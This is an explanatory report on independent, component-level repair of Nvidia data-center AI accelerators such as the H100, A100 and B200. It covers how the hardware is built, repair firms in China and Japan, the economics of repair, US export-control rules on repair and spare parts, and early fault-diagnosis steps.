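# Component-level repair of AI accelerators outside official vendor channels

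## The parts of an AI accelerator and the levels at which it can be repaired

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning. In most data centers it is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, with its own memory and circuit board. When one breaks, the maker or a server company normally takes it back and sends a working one. In component-level repair, a technician instead finds the failed part, replaces it and returns the same unit to work.

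China is the best-known case of repair outside the maker's channels. The United States banned the export of Nvidia's A100 and H100 accelerators to China in September 2022, and Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips there. Many of these chips reached China anyway. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reported that around a dozen small firms were repairing them by mid-2025, and that industry sources expected an Nvidia GPU to run for two to five years before it needed repair. What these firms can repair depends on how the hardware is assembled.

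### From the die to the server

The processor die in Nvidia's H100, for example, is a single piece of silicon of 814 square millimeters with 80 billion transistors. The full design has 144 computing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, but Nvidia enables only 132 or 114 of them, depending on the version (Nvidia, 2022). This margin lets the company sell dies with a few defective blocks, but a repairer cannot replace a block inside a die. If the die has failed, the unit is worth only the value of its other parts.

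The stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the die. Each is a pile of thin memory chips on top of a logic chip, with vertical metal connections running through the silicon. Six stacks are visible on the bare H100 package, but only five are working stacks, which together hold 80 GB. ServeTheHome's *Checking out the NVIDIA H100 in Our First Look at Hopper* (2022) explains that the sixth is there for manufacturing yield or structural support, so it is not a spare.

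The die and the memory exchange data over thousands of wires. In the H100, ten 512-bit controllers serve the five memory stacks, so each stack has 1,024 data lines, plus wiring for power and control. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that neither a circuit board nor a package substrate can carry wires that densely. The chips therefore sit on an interposer, a finely wired layer that connects the die to the stacks. The interposer sits on the package substrate, in effect a small circuit board that spreads the connections out to a coarser spacing. A grid of solder balls joins the substrate to the main board. A hardened resin called underfill fills the gap between a chip and the surface below it, which protects the joints but makes the chip hard to remove.

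The GPU package consists of everything from the die down to the substrate. Someone working on the circuit board treats the package as a single large, expensive part.

The board around it mostly supplies power. The H100 in its SXM form, Nvidia's plug-in module for servers, can draw 700 watts, which the processor needs at roughly 1 volt. Switching chips called power stages lower the supply voltage, and coils called inductors smooth the current. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Hopper H100 SXM5 Pictured* describes 29 inductors with two power stages each and three with one, for a total of 61 stages. If all 700 watts reached the processor at 1 volt, the board would deliver 700 amperes, or between 11 and 12 amperes per stage. The processor gets less than this in practice because the memory takes a share, but the estimate shows why the board needs so many stages. This circuitry covers far more of the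 module than the package does, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured*, so most of what a technician can reach with soldering tools belongs to the power supply.

The module plugs into a baseboard through a proprietary connector on its underside. The standard H100 baseboard carries eight modules and four NVSwitch chips, which pass data between the GPUs. The server around it adds ordinary processors, power supplies, fans, drives and network cards.

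### Cards, modules and Blackwell boards

Nvidia also sells the H100 as a PCIe card, which fits a standard expansion slot. The card has the same die with fewer blocks enabled (114 against 132) and an older type of HBM. It is much more convenient for a repairer because any server with a suitable slot, power lead and airflow can run it. An SXM module needs a matching baseboard and is not sold separately at retail. If a baseboard fails, the owner cannot use its eight modules, even if they still work, until they find another baseboard.

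The Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, comes in two very different forms. One is still the eight-GPU server, but with a larger GPU package. A TechInsights (2025) teardown of the B200 found two processor dies and eight HBM stacks inside. The other, the GB200, is made for whole racks and has no separate GPU module. It uses a board called Bianca, which holds two GPUs and a central processor (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024, *GB200 Hardware Architecture*). SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Christmas Present* adds that the central processor's memory and the voltage regulators are on the same circuit board.

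According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* (2025), which cites the Financial Times, Nvidia planned to make the GPU removable again in the next version, the GB300, but went back to Bianca, which rules out replacing individual GPUs, after suppliers reported installation problems. The newer Rubin rack keeps the arrangement. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a module with two GPUs and one processor, although the processor's memory now sits in sockets. It also reports that a tray without internal cables cuts assembly from two hours to five minutes. Exchanging a module should therefore be quicker, but each exchange still removes two GPUs and a processor from the rack together. Nvidia also offers Rubin in the older eight-GPU form.

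### Four levels of repair

The coarsest repair replaces a whole server or baseboard. It requires lifting gear, screwdrivers and a complete replacement assembly, but no electronics skill beyond careful handling. In Lenovo's *Remove the H100 GPU baseboard*, the technician lays the assembly on a flat, static-protective surface, unscrews the GPUs one after another and installs a replacement board. The GPU modules can be reused.

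Exchanging a single module or card is finer work, but still mechanical. For a large air-cooled server, Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* calls for two people and a lift that can bear 400 pounds (181 kg). They disconnect the server, take out the power supplies, front fans and drives, and pull the GPU section onto the lift. Then they remove the plastic cover from the failed module, place a guide jig over its heat sink, loosen four screws in a fixed order with a torque screwdriver set to 0.6 newton-meters, and lift the module out by hand. They must also inspect the connectors, because Lenovo wants any module or baseboard with a damaged connector replaced. For liquid-cooled servers, Lenovo's *Install the H100 GPU complex* requires special service and fixture kits. In every case, the most important part is a working replacement module.

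Lenovo treats the GPU and its heat sink as one part and forbids separating them, but board-level repair starts with separating them to expose the circuit board. The technician then finds the faulty component and replaces it. Diagnosing the fault takes as much skill as soldering. The work requires measuring instruments, soldering and hot-air tools, a heater that warms the board from below, and a replacement component with the right electrical properties.

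Rework usually means removing a soldered component and refitting or replacing it. Electronics manufacturers use the term more strictly. In *Rework and repair*, the training company PIEK counts the job as rework only if the finished assembly fully meets the stated criteria. A workshop without the maker's drawings has to use its own criteria, chiefly whether the unit runs reliably under load.

Rework also covers the GPU package, the largest part on the board. A technician can heat the package until its solder melts, lift it off, clean the contacts and give it a new grid of solder balls, a step called reballing. Moving a working package from a dead board to another board in this way is called a package transplant. It counts as board-level repair because the package stays sealed. The trade body IPC included reballing in its *Rework, Modification and Repair of Electronic Assemblies* (2007), and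 the 2017 edition added procedures for ball-grid packages with focused infrared heaters. These instructions are generic, however, and practicing on H100 packages is expensive.

The last level of repair is to open the GPU package and replace something inside it, in practice a memory stack. This requires the tools of a chip-packaging plant. The machines that build HBM stacks must place chips to within a few micrometers, sometimes less than one, because the vertical connections are only about 40 micrometers apart. Mounting a finished stack on an interposer is a separate step, but it is also far beyond hand soldering because each stack has more than a thousand wires. The repairer would also need a compatible stack and a way to get through the underfill without damaging the neighboring chips. These difficulties matter because many faults are in the memory. Patel and colleagues cite data from the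 largest data-center operators in which HBM is the leading cause of GPU failures.

### The official route

Vendor repair goes no deeper than replacing whole modules. Nvidia's manual for its DGX H100 and H200 servers lists parts that a customer may replace, including fans, power supplies, drives, network cards and the battery, but no GPUs. For the GB200 rack, Nvidia (2025) limits the list to power supplies, their management modules and cache drives. Lenovo reserves GPU board replacement for trained technicians, and its *SXM5 GPU board assembly replacement (trained technician only)* requires certification by the company's own service arm.

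To return a GPU, a customer must first show that it is at fault. Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023), which covers return material authorization (RMA) for data-center cards, asks for system logs and results from a hardware test called the Field Diagnostic. It also recommends checking the power cables, reseating the card, trying a known good card in its place and trying the suspect card in another machine. The criteria for memory faults are more specific. A GPU can replace bad memory rows with spare ones, and Nvidia's *RMA Policy* allows a return once this mechanism has failed and the diagnostic confirms the failure. The mechanism counts as failed if, for example, another uncorrectable error occurs in a memory bank where the GPU has already replaced eight rows.

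An engineer then checks the fault and the customer's entitlement. Under Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), the replacement ships by the next business day after approval, possibly before the customer has sent back the old part. The customer has ten days to return the old part and otherwise pays list price for the new one. Nvidia may supply new or refurbished units, so some returned hardware is presumably repaired inside the official channel too. Under Lenovo's warranty (2023), the part Lenovo takes away becomes its property.

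The warranty on an Nvidia GPU normally lasts three years, and sources told BNN Bloomberg that the company usually replaces a defective unit within that time. Under the DGX conditions, Nvidia ends the service when the product passes to another party, and it excludes damage from repairs by anyone but itself and its authorized representatives. A second-hand server may therefore have no cover even in a country where Nvidia is free to sell. Nvidia also pays for return shipping only if the goods are cleared for export.

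### Why vendors swap and cut-off owners repair

This system makes sense for a company with new stock. One failed module can stop a machine that has seven working ones, and a swap gets the machine running again before anyone finds out which of several hundred small parts failed. Nvidia gives fast replacement and root-cause analysis as the two aims of its return process, and the analysis is easier when failed units come back to one place. Replacement also costs the maker less than it would cost anyone else. In their GB200 analysis, Patel and colleagues assume a 75 percent gross margin for Nvidia, which means a module costs the company about a quarter of its selling price. When demand exceeds supply, the true cost is higher because Nvidia could have sold each replacement, and refurbished units become more attractive.

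An owner whom Nvidia is not allowed to supply can use the same tools as other owners but has no replacement to install. Nvidia's position is that such an owner should not be running the hardware at all. A spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support is a "nonstarter". The repair workshops' business is evidence that such use is possible, but these owners do have to manage without the approved hardware, software and support.

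The owner still has the dead hardware, which no vendor has collected. A dead or sacrificed accelerator from which someone takes parts is a donor unit, and keeping some units running with parts from others is cannibalization. The value of cannibalization depends on the level of repair. Suppose two eight-module servers have one dead module each. Moving a good module from one server to the other produces one full server and one with six working modules. This helps if the work needs all eight together, but the owner still has only fourteen working modules. If one dead module has a sound package on a ruined board and the other has a ruined package on a sound board, successfully moving the sound package to the sound board produces a fifteenth.

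## Who repairs accelerators independently, and what they charge

Most of what outsiders know about independent repair in China comes from two Shenzhen firms that Reuters interviewed for a July 2025 investigation, which BNN Bloomberg carried. Repairing Nvidia GPUs is legal in China, but the sources withheld their names to avoid attention from the American or Chinese authorities.

### Two firms in Shenzhen

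The first firm had been fixing gaming GPUs for 15 years when it took on AI accelerators in late 2024. Business was good enough that its owners set up a separate company for these orders. By mid-2025 that company was repairing up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and charging 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each, depending on the fault. The second firm rented out GPUs until it switched to repair in 2025. It said it could repair up to 200 chips a month, for about 10 percent of each GPU's original price. Both firms mostly fix H100s, but also A100s and some other models.

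Repair firms usually offer software testing, fan repair, diagnosis and repair of circuit-board and memory faults, and replacement of broken parts, according to Reuters. These jobs vary widely in difficulty. Data-center GPUs generally rely on the server's fans, so a fan repair may not involve the GPU, and a software test may find nothing that needs soldering. If the firms count such jobs, 500 repairs a month could mean far fewer than 500 dead accelerators restored to working order. It is also unclear what "memory repair" means for an H100, whose memory is sealed inside the GPU package.

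The first firm's social media advertising shows a room with space for 256 servers, where it simulates a customer's data center to test repairs. With eight GPUs per server, the room would hold 2,048 accelerators, four times the firm's best monthly volume. If these were all H100 modules at full load, the GPUs alone would draw about 1.4 megawatts. The figure of 256 is therefore probably the room's capacity rather than the number of servers running in it.

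Other outlets soon made the trade look larger. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* changed Reuters' "around a dozen" firms to "at least a dozen", located them all in Shenzhen, and said the test room held 256 actual servers. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* reached its headline number by assuming that roughly twelve similar firms work at the first firm's pace all year. The two firms' own maximums total 8,400 chips a year. Reuters reported no volumes for the others, and the estimate of a dozen firms came from these two.

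Both firms also benefit from appearing busy, because an owner with failing H100s will prefer a workshop that has already fixed hundreds. At the stated prices, 500 repairs a month would bring in 5 to 10 million yuan ($700,000 to $1.4 million). The Reuters article contains no success rate from either firm and no customer's account of how a repaired unit held up.

Unnamed industry sources estimated that an Nvidia GPU runs for two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily the owner uses it and how often they maintain it. If these sources are repairers, their estimate may well be too low, because they mainly see units that have failed, not ones that still work after six years. They also gave a plausible reason for the growth in orders, which is that some of the A100s and H100s in China had been running around the clock for years and more of them were failing.

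### A workshop in Zhengzhou

The evidence of the skill involved is better. In 2025, the hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and filmed a repair from start to finish. It released *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* as a video that August and as a written article that December.

The workshop is in Zhengzhou, and customers from all over China find it through its owner's channel on the video site Bilibili. The staff test about 50 graphics cards a day. Replacing the GPU itself is one of their main fixes, and the owner called it the easy part. They also strip good components from dead boards for use in later repairs. They have schematics for older models, but schematics for the newest cards take a while to appear. They told Gamers Nexus that they cannot repair Intel's cards because they lack information and experience.

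The card in the demonstration was an RTX 4090, a gaming model that the United States also restricts. It worked, but it had been through six recorded repair steps, and the staff expected the board to fail again. They decided to move its GPU and memory to a new board and also double the memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes. Nvidia does not sell a 48-gigabyte 4090. The workshop buys the boards from a supplier that designs them for this conversion and delivers them with the power circuitry installed.

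A technician heated the old card to 260°C for about five minutes and lifted off the GPU. Another removed the memory chips one at a time, using a heater under the board and a hot-air tool above it. The staff cleaned the memory chips and reballed them, using a metal template to position the solder balls. They did the same for the GPU, lined it up on the new board in a jig and heated the assembly until the solder melted. After it had cooled, someone held a heat sink against the GPU by hand and switched on the power. The card produced a picture and detected its memory. The job took about two hours.

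The staff put their success rate for this operation at 99 percent. But when the card started, they said through the interpreter that it usually does not turn on the first time. If both statements are right, the 99 percent must include cards that needed more than one attempt. The figure is also the workshop's own, and it covers only whether a card works on the day of the repair, not whether it still works months later.

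The repair speed makes the Shenzhen volumes believable. If an average repair took two hours of one technician's time, 500 repairs a month would take 1,000 hours, which is full-time work for about six people. At ten hours a repair, the same volume would require about thirty people.

How much of this carries over to an H100 is less clear. The technicians can already lift a large package and solder it down again, which an H100 package transplant also requires. But the 4090's GPU package is simpler than an H100's, and its memory chips sit on the circuit board, where a hot-air tool can reach them. An unofficial supplier also sells new 4090 boards complete with power circuitry, while an H100 repairer without such a supplier needs a board from a donor unit. Ruining a 4090 while learning costs a workshop a few thousand dollars, compared with tens of thousands for an H100.

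Gamers Nexus found altered data-center accelerators in use at a university rather than in a repair shop. Vinci Chow, an academic in Hong Kong who runs the university's GPU servers, showed the crew an A100 in a PCIe card's casing that the computer identified as an SXM module. Chow guessed that someone had assembled it from a spare module and a spare casing. Another of the university's converted A100s has a broken link to neighboring GPUs, perhaps because it had failed inspection at the factory. It cost less than a fully working one, and the fault doesn't affect jobs that need only one GPU. These units are evidence that people outside Nvidia can rebuild an A100 into a working form Nvidia did not intend, but they don't show whether failed A100s can be repaired, since nobody knows whether these ever broke down.

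### An advertised service in Japan

Ensei, a Hong Kong-registered company, offers to repair H100s and H200s in Japan. The information here comes only from its own advertisement, *Datacenter GPU Repair*, which gives more specific details than the Shenzhen firms gave Reuters. Repairs cost $2,000 to $8,000, with connectors at the low end and memory work at the high end. A diagnosis alone costs $350 and includes a report with X-ray images. If Ensei cannot fix the unit, the customer pays only the diagnosis fee.

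The company promises a diagnosis within one to three working days and a repair within three to seven more once the customer accepts the quote. It lists burned-out power stages, cracked solder joints, broken circuit-board traces and damaged connectors among the faults it repairs. It also claims to replace individual HBM stacks, which normally requires chip-packaging equipment. It does not accept A100s, Blackwell models, or boards with cracked substrates or severe corrosion. For customers with many failures, it offers discounts of 15 percent for 10 or more units and 20 percent for 50 or more, and it will send an engineer to a data center anywhere in the world. It buys its parts through suppliers in China.

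Nvidia replaces defective H100s and H200s for buyers with a valid warranty, although Ensei tells customers that Nvidia won't repair them. Ensei's offer makes sense for owners without a warranty. Ensei also says its repairs cost 10 to 25 percent of a replacement, which it prices at $25,000 to $40,000 or more, but those figures give a range of 5 percent (a $2,000 repair against a $40,000 replacement) to 32 percent ($8,000 against $25,000).

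Ensei's advertisement doesn't include a success rate, the number of completed repairs, a named customer or a street address in Japan. It is on a hosting service's subdomain rather than Ensei's own domain, so it may be a test of demand. Ensei guarantees its repairs for 90 days, while Nvidia usually guarantees a new GPU for three years. After the 90 days, the customer bears the risk of another failure, though the short guarantee does not mean that the repairs fail early.

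### Why owners pay for uncertain repairs

Given the prices, the repair trade could be busy even if most repairs fail, because an owner with no cheap replacement should be willing to risk a failed repair.

Suppose the owner pays *C* whether or not the repair works, a replacement costs *V*, and a repaired unit lasts a fraction *f* as long as the replacement. The repair is worth trying if its chance of success is greater than *C*/(*f* × *V*). The H20, a weaker model that Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules, can serve as an example. Industry sources told Reuters that a server with eight H20s would probably cost more than 1 million yuan, which is at least 125,000 yuan per GPU, including its share of the server. If the repaired unit lasts as long as a new one, a success rate of 8 to 16 percent justifies a charge of 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. If it lasts half as long, the required rate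 is 16 to 32 percent, so it could still make sense to pay a workshop that fails two times out of three.

This calculation leaves out the value of the dead unit's parts, which a botched repair may destroy. It also gives only a minimum success rate, and the true rate could be much higher. Some repairs must succeed, because customers can tell at once whether a repaired accelerator works, and with around a dozen firms to choose from, they would soon leave one that returned mostly dead units. Durability is much harder for them to judge, since a failure after five months could be due to the repair, the unit's age or a new fault.

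Rising prices have since made it worthwhile to repair many A100s that were hardly worth fixing before. Five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price in China to as much as $82,000, according to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. If such a server holds eight GPUs, it now costs about $10,000 per GPU, up from about $3,400. A repair at 2025 rates would cost 41 to 82 percent of the old price per GPU and 14 to 27 percent of the new one.

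The same reasoning applies even more strongly to newer chips. Reuters found Chinese buyers turning to the B200 in 2025, when a server with eight cost more than 3 million yuan. By November 2026, traders in China were openly selling servers with eight of its successor, the B300, for up to $3.4 million, or $425,000 per GPU, which was five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). If a workshop charged 10 percent of a GPU's original American price, about $7,000 to $8,500, a 2 percent chance of success would be enough to justify the repair. These sales don't show that anyone in China can repair the machines.

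### Nvidia's "nonstarter"

Nvidia has said publicly for some time that using smuggled chips is futile. When the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion worth of its chips into China, Nvidia said that building data centers from smuggled products was "a losing proposition" because it services and supports only authorized products. It also told Reuters that such use was a "nonstarter", both technically and economically. In August, after American prosecutors charged two people with smuggling, Nvidia added that diverted products would get no service, support or updates. Gamers Nexus collected several of these statements and argued that they were meant to play down smuggling and keep lawmakers' attention off the company.

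Nvidia had a reason to make smuggling look pointless. Members of Congress from both parties were proposing to make chips trackable after sale, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said earlier in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang was still telling shareholders in June 2026 that data centers built on smuggled chips were unworkable. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports that by December he had conceded the smuggling.

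Taken literally, the technical half of the claim is wrong. Chow's university runs four A100s in a server it built entirely from parts sold on AliExpress. The hardest part to find was a 2,000-watt power supply. Sources also told Gamers Nexus that a buyer in China can get a separate warranty on a single PCIe card, presumably from the seller, so an owner can have cover without Nvidia's warranty. GPUs that have run around the clock for years, as Reuters' sources described, were usable for that time.

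The economic half of the argument is also weak for single units, since owners pay to have them repaired and, at these prices, have good reason to. One firm stopped renting out GPUs and began repairing them, evidently because it expected to earn more, although this may reflect a weak rental market as much as a strong repair trade.

Nvidia's claim is much more defensible if it is limited to large operators. The same sources who described warranties for single cards thought a complete eight-GPU system would be hard to service, and Chow said that getting enough Nvidia GPUs to expand was not possible. A university with four GPUs can wait two weeks for a repair, but an operator with thousands has failures all the time, and each may idle a whole server. Such an operator needs spare modules on hand and a workshop whose repairs succeed and last. The Shenzhen firms have not given the numbers needed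 to judge their repairs by that standard, which are how many of the 500 chips a month go back into service and how many of those are still running a year later.

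## What export law says about repair and spare parts

Under American law, whether a repair is legal depends mainly on how the accelerator reached its owner. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, continue to apply to a controlled item after it leaves the United States. They also cover many products that foreign factories make with American technology. An H100 built in Taiwan is therefore still subject to the EAR while being repaired in Shenzhen.

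### General Prohibition Ten

The EAR do not specifically ban repairing accelerators in China. The closest provision is General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *Part 736*. Under the text in force in late November 2026, nobody may buy, sell, store, use, transport "or otherwise service, in whole or in part" an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has violated, or is about to violate, the export rules in connection with it.

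The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a workshop gains little by not asking where a GPU came from. The meaning of "service" is less clear. The word ends a list of mostly commercial and shipping verbs, and a lawyer could argue that it means handling goods rather than repairing them. That argument would not help a workshop much, because the list also includes "store" and "use". The workshop has to store the GPU during the repair, and the customer intends to use it afterward.

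The prohibition also covers foreigners. BIS's *Part 764*, on enforcement, repeats it for any "person", and *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, which concerns old shipments to Libya, adds that this includes non-American third parties. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines or issue a denial order, which cuts a firm off from goods subject to the EAR.

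### The exception for repairs

Sending a controlled part to China normally requires a license. A license exception is a standing permission to ship without one, and License Exception RPL covers servicing and replacement parts. For advanced chips and HBM bound for China, BIS allows only a short list of exceptions. eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* included RPL on that list in July 2026. A November 2026 rule abolished several exceptions dating from January 2025, but RPL is much older.

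In its August 2026 text, eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* requires each new part to replace one old part in lawfully exported equipment, without improving the equipment. The supplier must be the original exporter or must have confirmed that the original export was authorized. The old part must be destroyed or returned to the supplier, so the owner cannot keep it as a donor for other repairs. The exception does not allow a supplier to build up a stock of spares abroad, only to replenish spares that BIS authorized along with the equipment.

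It is unclear how much of a server counts as a part. RPL covers subassemblies, such as a circuit board with its components mounted, but not major subsystems built from several subassemblies. A single SXM module looks like a subassembly, and a baseboard with eight modules looks like a major subsystem. But the text does not mention accelerators, and BIS could classify them differently.

A separate paragraph allows a supplier to replace a whole defective item. The supplier may charge only for transport and labor, and the original must have been exported under a license or other authorization that BIS granted. That requirement probably excludes A100s exported before the ban, which needed no license. The paragraph also excludes equipment worn out from normal use, although the rules for parts allow a supplier to replace worn parts.

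RPL also allows a repairer outside China to return an item it received for servicing. For most countries in China's group, the shipper must be the firm that held the original license, and the end user must be unchanged. The paragraph with these conditions leaves China out. This omission is more naturally read as exempting China from the conditions than as denying it the permission altogether, because the general paragraph allows returns to any destination that the EAR do not otherwise prohibit.

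### High-bandwidth memory as a separate part

BIS has controlled HBM as a product in its own right since December 2, 2024, with a compliance date of December 31 for most of the rule's provisions, according to *New BIS License Type C71* (2024). Suppliers now need a license to ship HBM stacks to China, and sellers need one to transfer them between companies within China.

The same rule created an exception for HBM, but it is useless for repair. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires the company that designed the finished chip to buy the memory directly, and the supplier to ship it straight to the packaging site. Sales to distributors do not qualify. In most cases the finished package must also stay below the performance thresholds for controlled AI chips, which the H100 exceeds.

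The memory must have a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The five stacks in an H100 SXM module together transfer about 3,350 gigabytes per second, or 670 each. If a stack covers about 110 square millimeters, its bandwidth density is about 6, nearly twice the limit.

RPL is formally available for HBM as well, so a supplier could in principle send one new stack to repair one lawfully exported package. This is mostly theoretical, because the job needs a packaging plant and the supplier could not include a second stack in case the first attempt failed. Some firms reportedly salvage memory from other packages. The same control presumably applies when one company sells that memory to another, but the HBM provisions do not mention salvaged stacks.

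### Four ways an accelerator can reach its owner

An A100 that Nvidia sold to a Chinese buyer before September 2022 reached China lawfully. Any local workshop may repair it, and Chinese suppliers may provide ordinary parts such as capacitors. A foreign supplier may send controlled parts under the RPL exception. A dealer inside China may do the same, because an exception that covers reexports also covers transfers within a country on the same terms, according to BIS's *Part 740*. The Reuters report that BNN Bloomberg carried is therefore too broad in describing Nvidia as legally unable to repair or replace restricted products in China, since a narrow legal route seems to exist for these A100s.

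If the first owner of an A100 sold it to another Chinese company after the ban without a license, that sale may have been a violation, and General Prohibition Ten would then apply even though Nvidia exported the GPU legally. A workshop can rarely trace every owner of a five-year-old card. Owners who only move parts between their own machines avoid this problem because the parts do not change owners.

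More accelerators are being exported under license. In July 2025, Nvidia received permission to resume selling the H20. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to more powerful chips, at about the level of the H200. Each sale still needs a license. A local workshop may repair a licensed unit unless the license forbids it, and Nvidia may replace a defective one under RPL. But BIS can add a license condition that any replacement part needs a further license, which makes RPL unavailable for that unit. BIS does not publish individual licenses, so outsiders cannot tell how many contain this condition.

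Nobody who knows that an accelerator was smuggled may repair it, in China or elsewhere, and RPL is not available for it. Most H100s in China were smuggled, because the ban came before the H100's launch. Anyone who supplies a controlled part for a smuggled unit, such as another module or an HBM stack, needs a license that BIS is very unlikely to grant. General Prohibition Ten does not directly cover the sale of a generic capacitor, because the violation concerns the GPU. However, Part 764 separately forbids aiding a violation, and a supplier who knows the capacitor is for a smuggled GPU might be doing that.

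In a third country, whether a repair is lawful depends on how the chips got there and who owns them. A Japanese company that bought its H200s lawfully can take them to any repairer, and Nvidia can supply parts. But since November 2023, BIS has required a license to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips go to another country such as Japan, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. If the exporter had no such license, General Prohibition Ten applies in Japan too.

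Returning a GPU to China after repair in Japan is a new export, for which the repairer needs either a license or RPL, and RPL does not cover smuggled goods. The H100 repairs that Ensei advertises in Japan are therefore legally straightforward for a Japanese owner, but not for most Chinese owners.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can also rent accelerators in data centers abroad, but a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this and also affects repair in those data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure combines a chip's speed with the bit length of its calculations. An H100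 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers.

The rule treats a replacement module like any other advanced chip, so a supplier needs a license to send one to such a data center. License Exception RPL does not appear to remove this requirement, because the new rule controls end use and Part 736 generally allows license exceptions only for other kinds of prohibition. Power stages and other ordinary board components are not covered items, so an operator can still repair boards with them. The rule also does not cover HBM sold separately, although few data centers could use it.

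Data centers that were already above the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that misses the deadline could keep its machines but lose its supply of replacements, leaving it in much the same position as an owner in China.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American-owned customers. Other operators in these countries may now have to show that a replacement qualifies for RPL, or wait for a license. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so parts of it may change.

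### Location checks

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to reveal their location. In mid-November 2026 it was still a bill, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it among three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defense act. Exporters could comply through inspections, company statements or a signal from the GPU. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them.

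The Chip Security Act would do little about GPUs already smuggled into China. The committee version of March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. New replacement modules would need one. An older unit sent abroad for repair might also need one before it could return, since the return is another export.

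Transplanting a GPU package to another board could make an honest repair look like diversion under any of these methods. If an inspector identifies a module by a number on its board, the chip appears to have a new identity after the move. A signal tied to the die would still give the old identity, but from a board with a different serial number.

### Chinese law and the limits of enforcement

Reuters reported in July 2025, in an article carried by BNN Bloomberg, that trading and repairing these GPUs is legal in China. It cited no Chinese statute and did not mention importing, which is a separate matter under customs law. Later in 2025, according to press reports, the Chinese government told new data centers with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Such guidance restricts what an operator may install but does not make it an offense to repair a GPU that a private company already runs.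 It could still reduce demand for repair, because a state-funded center that has to remove its foreign chips has no reason to fix them. Repair for private owners was probably still legal in December 2026, but the evidence is thin.

If so, a workshop that uses only local labor and generic parts faces little practical risk from American law. General Prohibition Ten still applies to the workshop, because the GPU remains subject to the EAR whatever parts go into it. But American officials cannot search a workshop in Shenzhen without Chinese cooperation, and the two countries have no extradition treaty. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the workshop knew about the violation. One of the Shenzhen firms advertised, which suggests it was not very worried, though it stayed anonymous in the press.

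A denial order would hurt a workshop mainly through its suppliers and customers, who could violate the order themselves by dealing with it. They may need American goods even if the workshop buys its power stages locally and does not. The United States can also enforce the EAR against a repairer in Japan, a memory maker or Nvidia, because they all have assets or business within its reach. A Chinese workshop can therefore keep replacing power stages with little risk, but it cannot count on a steady legal supply of new modules, GPU packages or HBM.

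## Finding the fault and deciding whether to repair

When an accelerator stops working, the fault may be in a program, a cable, the cooling or the server rather than in the accelerator itself. A repairer therefore starts with checks that cost almost nothing and opens the module only if they don't explain the problem. The later steps, which need more equipment and can cause damage, are meant to find out whether the fault is on the circuit board, where a workshop can probably fix it, or inside the GPU package, where it usually cannot.

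### Ruling out the software, the cooling and the server

In an older troubleshooting guide, Nvidia tells operators to save a log of the fault, restart the machine and save a second log. A fault that never returns was not a permanent failure. If it does return, the next things to check are the driver, the firmware and the power cables. According to *GPU Hardware Failure*, a support page from the server builder Exxact, faulty motherboards, riser cards, slots and power supplies often make a GPU look dead.

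Dell's XE9680, an eight-GPU server, has a fault of this kind that makes one or more GPUs vanish from the system, with the same error codes as a dead module. Dell's *PowerEdge:XE9680* attributes this to the retimers, chips that restore the signal between the server's processors and the GPUs. A missing GPU may come back after the owner cuts and restores the power, and a different one may vanish next time. Dell recommends updating the firmware first. It lists corrected versions for the H100 and H200, but as of May 2026 it had none for the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China.

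Overheating can also look like a failing chip, because a hot GPU slows down to protect itself. Nvidia's test software, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), reports a thermal violation if the GPU gets too hot during a test. If the clock speed drops as well, the GPU is probably overheating, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs*. A new fan or fresh thermal paste under the heat sink may be enough to fix it.

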